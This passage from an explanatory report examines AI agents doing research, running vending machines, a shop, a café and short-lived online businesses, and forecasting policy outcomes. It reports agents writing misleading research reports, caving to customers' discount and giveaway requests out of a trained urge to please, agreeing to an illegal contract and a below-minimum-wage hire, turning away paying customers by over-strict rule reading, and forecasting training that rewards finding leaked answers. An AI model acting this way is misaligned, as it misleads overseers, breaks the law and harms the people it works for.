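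Some of the trouble could have come from the harness. A software fault forced it to restart one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. The two papers had similar problems despite this difference, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the fault mattered much. They also intervened by extending the deadline by a day, which is included in the six days, and by asking for clearer writing.

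As a further check, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found a dataset with real changes instead of artificial ones, but it still made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews and other records so that people with different views can check them. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results describe agents from mid-2026. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but not how they compare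 with a person under the same deadline.

### Choosing what to study

In all of these studies, people chose the problem. There is much less evidence about whether agents can choose good problems, partly because experts disagree about what a good choice is.

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model predicts which proposal experienced researchers prefer. At first, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Anthropic kept only the choices they felt strongly about. Further filtering raised the estimated agreement to 77% in the final set.

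The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing. It also scored well below the researchers' 77%, so disagreement among researchers doesn't fully explain its low score. However, TASTE selects pairs on which people agree, which removes the most contested choices, and a preferred proposal may still turn out badly when carried out. TASTE therefore measures agreement with researchers' opinions more directly than the ability to pick fruitful questions.

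### How much AI is speeding up research

Agents could speed up research a great deal without being able to run a whole project. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure this speedup from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

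METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

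METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

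These figures measure how fast models are improving at tasks with clear answers. They are good evidence that research aimed at such tasks has sped up, but they don't show that agents choose the research questions or that models are improving as quickly at work that nobody can score.

OpenAI gave a more concrete example of time saved. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks.

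### Whether the remaining steps hold back the rest

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. She calculates that if each improvement in AI also speeds up the next, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, objects that the benchmarks behind such forecasts cover only narrow tasks that are easy to verify.

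A formula from computing called *Amdahl's law* shows why the other tasks could matter so much. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

total speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and running experiments and 20 on choosing questions and judging results. If AI makes the coding and experiments 100 times faster, they take 0.8 days, and the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times faster.

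By the same formula, AI needs to take over only about half of the work to double a project's speed, if it does that half almost instantly. So even if an estimate like METR's is right, people could still be doing all of the open-ended work. The comparison is rough because progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on how long people work.

However, the share of work left to humans may shrink. If AI learns to do half of the choosing and judging, p rises from 80% to 90% and the speed-up rises from 4.8 to about 9.2. At 95%, the speed-up is nearly 17. Each step that AI takes over makes the earlier gains more valuable, so a low limit today doesn't imply a low limit next year.

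Judgment may also become less necessary. If one idea in ten works and each test takes little time and computing power, a team that tries 20 ideas has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, even if it picks them at random. Much of the work at leading AI companies may suit this approach, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that work depends on open-ended research. But the approach requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success. It doesn't help much when each test needs a huge training run or when experts can't agree which results are valuable.

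Jaffe and Sherburn show how much depends on the remaining steps. When they put TasteVal's trend into a published forecasting model of AI development, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. This assumes that models improve as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, and TasteVal doesn't measure how well they choose problems. In a separate economic model, progress sustains itself under most of the plausible assumptions if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

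The remaining work could also grow. If agents produce many more results, and some of their reports are as misleading as those in InnovationEval, people will have more to check. In the 100-day project, ten extra days of checking would cut the speed-up from 4.8 to about 3.2.

Untested hypotheses could pile up too. When a test means growing cells or following patients, an agent that produces hypotheses faster still has to wait for the results, and choosing which to test first matters more as the list grows.

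## Management work, from vending machines to whole businesses

A shopkeeper who sells a can of soda sees the sale at once, but learns only at the end of the month whether the shop made money, and perhaps only after a year whether customers keep coming back. These signals can conflict, as when a price cut pleases a customer today but leaves the shop short of cash later. An agent running a business gets plenty of feedback, so its results depend partly on which signals it follows.

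Much of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of real businesses. Since 2025, its agents have run office vending machines, a shop, a café and 15 online companies.

### A month of discounts

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small fridge in Anthropic's office as a shop for about a month. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent was told to make a profit, but it lost money. Customers talked it into many discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

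When an agent gives a customer a discount, the customer thanks it in the same conversation, but the cost appears only later in the shop's balance, mixed with every other sale and purchase. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. A 25% discount takes 75 cents off the price, which is three-quarters of the shop's $1 profit.

Delay explains only some of the losses. The agent also persisted in several mistakes despite prompt, clear criticism. One customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but the agent changed nothing. Another asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic employees when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

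In other cases the agent could have avoided the loss by checking first. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought cubes to sell at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests. If so, the model had learned from feedback during training to please whoever it was talking to, and a falling balance was too weak a signal to overcome that habit. Anthropic also blames poor tools and memory. It suggests that reinforcement learning could eventually reward sound business decisions, though someone would first have to determine which decisions were sound.

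### What improved the vending business

Later in the year, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and better inventory records.

Anthropic counts set procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The inventory records also showed what the agent had paid for each item. With these changes, the agent saw the cost before making an offer, so it no longer had to wait for a loss to learn about it.

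The supervising agent, named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up an item's full price rather than part of it. Tracking only the number of discounts would therefore have made the supervision look much more successful than it was. Seymour Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, so its reviews added little independent feedback. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash.

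A third agent, which designed custom clothing and other merchandise, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate. Clearer instructions reduced unwise discounts, but employees also grew tired of asking for them, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing. Anthropic made these changes together or in overlapping stages, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

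The agents remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and its supervisor were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases the agent backed down as soon as it got clear feedback, but it got that feedback only because colleagues volunteered it.

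A customer who wants free goods has no reason to volunteer information. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the system in their newsroom talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. Theory predicts that people may misreport their preferences when they know their answers will affect them, and the reporters did so here. The agent couldn't ignore customers' messages because it also relied on them to learn what people wanted to buy.

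In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic ran so well that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's own figures also show improvement.

### A year of trading in a simulator

Simulation makes it possible to test an agent on a year of business without waiting a year, and to repeat the test. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. The test is run five times, and the score is the average amount of money left at the end. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and puts even the top models at a small fraction of that. The $63,000 is not a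 score achieved by human players.

The simulator removes the wait in calendar time, but the agent still has to order stock before it knows what will sell. A single balance at the end of the year makes it hard to tell how much each decision contributed (the credit assignment problem). Averages over five runs are also noisy. If a model's final balance has a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about $900, and the averages of two such models would have to differ by about $2,500 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

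Real customers are also more inventive than simulated ones. A designer can program a demand for a refund, but probably wouldn't think of an illegal onion contract. Customers in Anthropic's office also used discounts the agent had given other people to bargain down the prices it had quoted them, so one generous decision could change what many later customers asked for. Anthropic says it set up the real shop partly because simulations miss such surprises.

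### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and talks to people by email and phone.

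Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that roughly $62,000 of the money was left after about four months. The shop had sold 800 items for about $25,000, while the computing power for Luna had cost about $26,000. The shop would therefore have made a small loss even without paying for goods, staff or premises.

Luna can see each sale as it happens, but a few sales carry little information. The shop sold eight hundred items in four months, or about seven a day. If it stocks 200 products, it has sold an average of four of each. A product with an expected four sales would sell two or fewer about 24% of the time by chance. Luna would therefore struggle to tell from the sales figures whether a higher price had put buyers off.

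Good judgment can make up for some of this. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although a label underneath showed a regular price of $25. A manager doesn't need sales data to predict how customers will react to that.

Some feedback never arrives. Luna originally planned to have no price tags and make customers phone it to ask for prices. A shopper who walks out instead of phoning doesn't appear in the sales records, so the plan could have failed for no visible reason. The human staff ignored the instruction and put up prices. Luna also failed to get permits for the shop's sign and awning, which one employee said a human manager would have obtained long before. Slow feedback hardly explains that, because Luna could have checked at any time whether the permits had come through.

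### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness, but it then lost track of the handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

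The lateness was obvious right away, but its cost was harder to see because customers who find a locked door leave no record. With a rule about lateness, though, a manager doesn't have to measure the lost sales each time. Luna had written such a rule, so Luna's main failure was one of memory.

Luna also showed little initiative. Over several months it gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but it did nothing further until Andon Labs asked it to do "a deep memory search" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026) for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was right for the job.

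Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to dismissal after more prompting from a member of Andon Labs' staff, who also told it about the earlier warnings. A formal warning was a reasonable next step under the handbook for a manager that didn't remember giving any. Luna's apparent leniency may therefore have been another effect of lost memory. The prompting also makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was Luna's own, since an agent that gives in to customers who want discounts may also give in to an owner who hints at a dismissal.

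Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Stan reports that Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star names the newer Opus 4.8.

People at Andon Labs, which legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna then chose a replacement too quickly. The candidate had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified. Nobody can know for months how well a new employee will work out, but Luna already had a warning in the missed interview.

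### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The café took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona also negotiated deals in which one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

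The boom didn't last. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. Many early customers had probably come out of curiosity. A screen in the café shows its revenue and balance in real time, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, so the early figures were prompt and accurate, but they were a poor guide to demand in the autumn.

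Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees, and bought 6,000 napkins for a tiny café. In The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Petersson attributes this erratic ordering to the limited amount of text that the model can read at once. When the record of an old order drops out of that text, the model can no longer use it. As in the beer distribution game, a complete list of past orders would largely solve the problem.

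Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times in two weeks. Each time, it had to place an expensive emergency order with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. The penalty for missing a deadline was quick and easy to understand, but it didn't prevent the next miss. A reminder might have helped more than better feedback.

Mona bought 120 eggs for a different reason. It didn't know basic facts about its own kitchen, which it could have learned by asking before it ordered. The café has no stove, and when staff told Mona this, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays this story and adds that the baristas began displaying Mona's odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

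### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which agents also had to come up with the business idea. Three models each got five companies, and each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. Under the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents couldn't send unsolicited messages or sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot, and they had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. The companies started on November 30 and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money.

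| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per company on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

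The calculation was right, whether or not it was pessimistic. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15 companies, because a new business usually has to spend money before it earns any. Suppose a company spends $300 in its first week to find out which advertisements work, then makes a profit of $50 a week. After 77 hours it is losing money and ranks below a company that did nothing. It breaks even six weeks after the first week and is about $2,250 ahead by the end of the year. Companies in a capability trap favour quick returns because they misread their results, but here the scoring made it sensible to avoid investing.

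A trial this short also leaves out most of what makes management slow to learn. It ends before customers can return, suppliers can lose patience or an employee can prove a bad hire. Neon readily promised customers things it didn't yet have. Over a longer period, that habit might have led to refunds and damaged its reputation.

The agents in this test therefore struggled more because feedback was scarce than because it was slow. Advertising brings visitors within hours, but ten of the 15 companies never made a sale. If a website sells to 2% of its visitors, there is a 27% chance that the first 65 will buy nothing. An agent that sees no sales at that point can't tell whether the product is hopeless or the company has been unlucky.

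Fable found customers but paid too much for them. Its company selling same-day funeral programmes made two sales worth $338 and lost $503, the largest loss of all, so it spent about $420 for each $169 sale. Another of its companies, which sold energy reports that builders need for permits, made four sales worth $316 and lost $134, so it spent about $450 in total.

Better selling could have let the permit company earn more than it spent. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal says about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. If the permit company sold at Fable's average rate, reaching 4% would have given it about nine sales worth around $740. The comparison is rough because the 4% figure doesn't come from people who had only three days to start a company from nothing.

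The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The gap between Astra and Fable is $113 per company, but results varied so much within each model that its standard error is about $88. Without the funeral company, Fable's average loss would have been $128. None of the figures include the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

### Would people have done better?

None of these trials gave a person the same business to run. A human manager with Luna's budget might also have lost money in the first four months of running a shop that sells books and candles in an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Labs believes a human would have dismissed the employee who was late much sooner, which is plausible but untested. Petersson's remark that people couldn't do much better with the vending machine is just as hard to check.

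The businesses also serve as publicity. Barmann describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it, and Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up its platform. Publicity affects the results by bringing in curious customers who may come only once, as probably happened at the café, and people who want to see whether they can trick the agent. The vending machines had unusual customers from the start. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, whose employees are likely to know more than most people about how to mislead a language model. Press coverage adds a further bias, because mistakes such as the 120 eggs are more likely to be reported than a week of correct orders.

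### Agents in ordinary companies

Ordinary companies could provide a better test by recording how well agents do on tasks that are easy to check, such as matching invoices to payments, and on tasks that are harder to check, such as choosing a supplier. Little public evidence on companies' use of agents separates the two kinds of task. Hong's tests at Epoch AI cover the work of a single research group, which may not resemble that of a bank or a factory.

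Records of where companies use agents would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose a company gives agents 80% of its invoice matching and 5% of its supplier choices. Agents may be worse at choosing suppliers, or managers may prefer to delegate work whose mistakes they can catch. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to compare the quality of agents' and employees' work on both tasks.

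The feedback agents get in a company also depends on whether anyone checks their work. Fortune (2026) describes a study by the consulting firm BCG of companies that present AI tools as "employees" and put them on the organisation chart. People who worked with such tools felt able to shift responsibility for the results to the technology. If this makes them check less carefully, the agent may get poor feedback even on tasks with a clear right answer. For example, if an agent makes a mistake in 10% of invoices and staff catch 80% of the mistakes, 2% of invoices go out wrong. If staff catch only half, 5% go out wrong, and the agent gets feedback on fewer of its mistakes.

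## Policy work, where outcomes take years and goals are disputed

A company can check its accounts to see whether it made money. A city that sets up a job-training programme has no equivalent figure. It may take ten years to find out whether the trainees have lasting work, the economy will have changed by then, and voters may disagree about whether the money should have gone to schools instead. ("Policy" here has its everyday meaning of a government's course of action, not the technical one from reinforcement learning.)

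*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls social problems of this kind *wicked*, and its account includes all three feedback problems. A policy's effects keep spreading for years, so no test of it is final. People can explain the same social problem in several ways, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. A society with many groups also has no "undisputable public good" to judge the result against. (Hogarth's wicked learning environments are a separate idea, which doesn't cover disputes about goals.) Rittel and Webber also noted that large public works are hard to undo. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, so it gets only one attempt, while an agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands.

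Some parts of policy work get much better feedback than others. When officials draft the rules for a training programme, a lawyer can spot an undefined term and they can use a spreadsheet to check that the budget adds up, but these checks don't show whether the rules will work. If officials forecast that 2,000 people will enrol by June, they will know in June whether they were right. To evaluate the programme, researchers must estimate how many trainees would have found work without it, which takes years and a comparison group. Deciding whether to keep the programme means weighing jobs against other uses of the money, and measurement can't settle how much weight each should get.

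Little public evidence exists on AI agents doing policy work, and most of it concerns forecasting. Hardly any studies follow an agent from designing a programme to learning its results, partly because such a study would take years.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that people use to predict a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting years to compare death rates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction.

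Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a trial of the new programme, in which the late outcome hasn't arrived yet. The other is a set of older records that contain both early and late outcomes, even if they don't show who took part in a programme. Researchers use the older records to calculate the *surrogate index*:

index(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

where S stands for a person's early outcomes, X for background such as age and past earnings, and Y for the late outcome. They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial and subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

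Suppose a programme raises early employment from 40% to 50%. In past data, people who had a job early on later worked 70% of the time, and everyone else later worked 30% of the time. The predictions for later employment are

with the programme: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

without it: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The predicted long-term effect is therefore 4 points. It is smaller than the early gain of 10 points because some people with early jobs lose them and some people without early jobs find work later.

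The prediction is right if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treated and untreated groups are alike apart from the programme, once researchers have adjusted for background. Random assignment achieves this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early outcomes and background, those who took part in the programme have the same late outcomes, on average, as those who didn't.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early outcomes and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the trial as in the older records.

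Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside County had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and tried to predict them. For the older records, they used 13,725 people from trials in three other counties, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

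The true effect in Riverside was a rise in employment of 6.4 percentage points, averaged over the nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating this effect from early data, in percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first but faded, so for years the average effect to date was much higher than the final average. With six quarters of data, the index came close to that final average seven and a half years early. It did nearly as well on earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

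Athey and colleagues knew the right answer, however. A researcher who didn't would see the estimate rise from 1.1 to 4.2 to 6.1 with no sure way to tell when it had risen far enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past trials, so that researchers know how much early data each kind of programme needs. Building the library would still require waiting for long-term results from enough programmes.

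The full data also allowed direct checks of two assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of data, but comparability failed. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. The index may still have worked because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

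The answer still depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers drop the surrogacy assumption and keep the other two, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain.

### How an early measure can mislead

Suppose the programme in the worked example gets its 10-point gain by placing people in jobs that last three months. These people later work 30% of the time, as they would have without the programme. The true long-term effect is zero, but the index still predicts a 4-point gain because the people in the past data had ordinary jobs. Surrogacy fails because, among people with early jobs, those in the programme later work 62% of the time and those outside it 70%. Nobody can see this difference until the late outcomes arrive.

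An unmeasured cause of both early and late outcomes can also make a surrogate index overestimate the long-term effect, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). Motivated people, for example, may find jobs sooner and also be more likely to stay in work. If motivation accounts for half of the 40-point gap between people with and without early jobs, a programme that supplies jobs but not motivation has a true effect of 2 points, not 4.

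The early measure can improve while the late one gets worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. If the extra 10% of people take quick jobs instead of finishing a course, and later work 20% of the time instead of 30%, the programme lowers later employment by 1 percentage point.

An agent that chooses programmes by their early results makes these failures more likely, because it looks for whatever raises the early measure most. Suppose one programme trains care workers and raises early employment by 6 points, all in lasting jobs. Another pays employers to take people on for three months and raises early employment by 20 points. The index predicts a long-term effect of 2.4 points for the training and 8 for the subsidy, so the agent picks the subsidy, which actually has no long-term effect. The index might be accurate for almost every past programme and still be wrong about the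 one the agent picks, as with any proxy that an agent optimises.

Taking more early measurements helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements, but people click on clickbait without being interested in the product. If the company also measures how long visitors stay on its website, it can detect clickbait more easily. A training programme could likewise record wages and whether people still have the same job after a year, though this would delay the feedback.

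*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares the two approaches at a company. When a computer learned a rule for choosing customers from one to six months of revenue, the rule did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from early data, were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. An agent would therefore do better to pursue a prediction of the late outcome than the early measure itself, as long as people keep checking the prediction against late results.

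### Learning to forecast from questions with known answers

People who disagree about whether a new tax is good policy can still agree on how much money it raised. Forecasting such results therefore avoids much of the dispute over goals, although the feedback is still late and noisy.

A common measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. Forecasts of 50% and 90% both average 0.25, so the accurate forecast scores best over many such events. But whenever the event happens, the overconfident forecast of 90% scores better than the accurate one, so a learner needs many results to tell accuracy from luck.

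Developers can avoid the wait by training on events whose outcomes are already known. The model receives only information from before the event, gives a probability, and is scored immediately. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a version using GRPO, where a 32-billion-parameter model makes four separate forecasts of each event. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

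*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two earlier studies improved Brier scores by 5 to 10% by training on outcomes. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One likely reason is that a model can memorise the answers to questions it sees repeatedly, and complete certainty earns the best score on a memorised question.

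*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports on an agent that also learned how to look for evidence. It trained on a single pass through more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then nearly a year old. The lead is tiny, but the agent cost about 5% as much to run.

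### When the answer leaks

This kind of training works only if the model can't find out what happened. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways the answer can leak. The agent's searches may return articles published after the event, or the model's original training text may describe the event. Either way, the score measures searching or recall instead of foresight.

Setting a date limit on a search engine doesn't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions with known answers and found leaks throughout. A page may keep an old date even after somebody updates it. The leaked documents made a model's forecasts look far more accurate than they were.

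Questions written with hindsight can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Fewer articles about it appear afterwards, so someone writing questions from later news is less likely to ask about its results. A model could then learn that any company in a question probably survived.

Leaks do more harm in training than in testing, where they inflate the agent's score. In training, they reward the agent for finding a later article that reveals the answer, a skill that is useless when nobody knows the answer yet.

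To close both leaks, Ye and colleagues gave models a fixed copy of public Reddit posts, let them read only posts from before a set date, and chose that date so that the model's training text did not cover the outcome. Searching the posts still helped most models when people had discussed the event beforehand. When the posts contained only speculation, searching made the forecasts worse, much as the typhoon warnings raised agents' costs in the supply-chain game.

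Leaks of outcomes into the training text also limit how far ahead an agent can learn to forecast. For questions that resolve in three months, developers can use events too recent to be in the model's training text. To train on ten-year forecasts in 2026, they need questions from 2016 or earlier, and a current model's training text covers most of what followed. They could use a model trained only on older text, but it would probably be less capable.

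### Agents against human forecasters

Live tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run several that compare AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. It scores the bot team on each yes-or-no question by

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual result ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual result about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots reached −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant.

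In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. A leaderboard in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows the superforecasters ahead on 20 April 2026, with a score of 70.9 to the best AI system's 67.9. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

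That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with current AI systems and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human standard does not change. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus results are better evidence because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same week.

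Agents have therefore nearly caught up with skilled people on work whose feedback is clear but late. Better general models and harnesses may explain much of this improvement, so we can't conclude that better feedback caused it. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside its own staff all used OpenAI's general-purpose models, from GPT-5.2 onwards.

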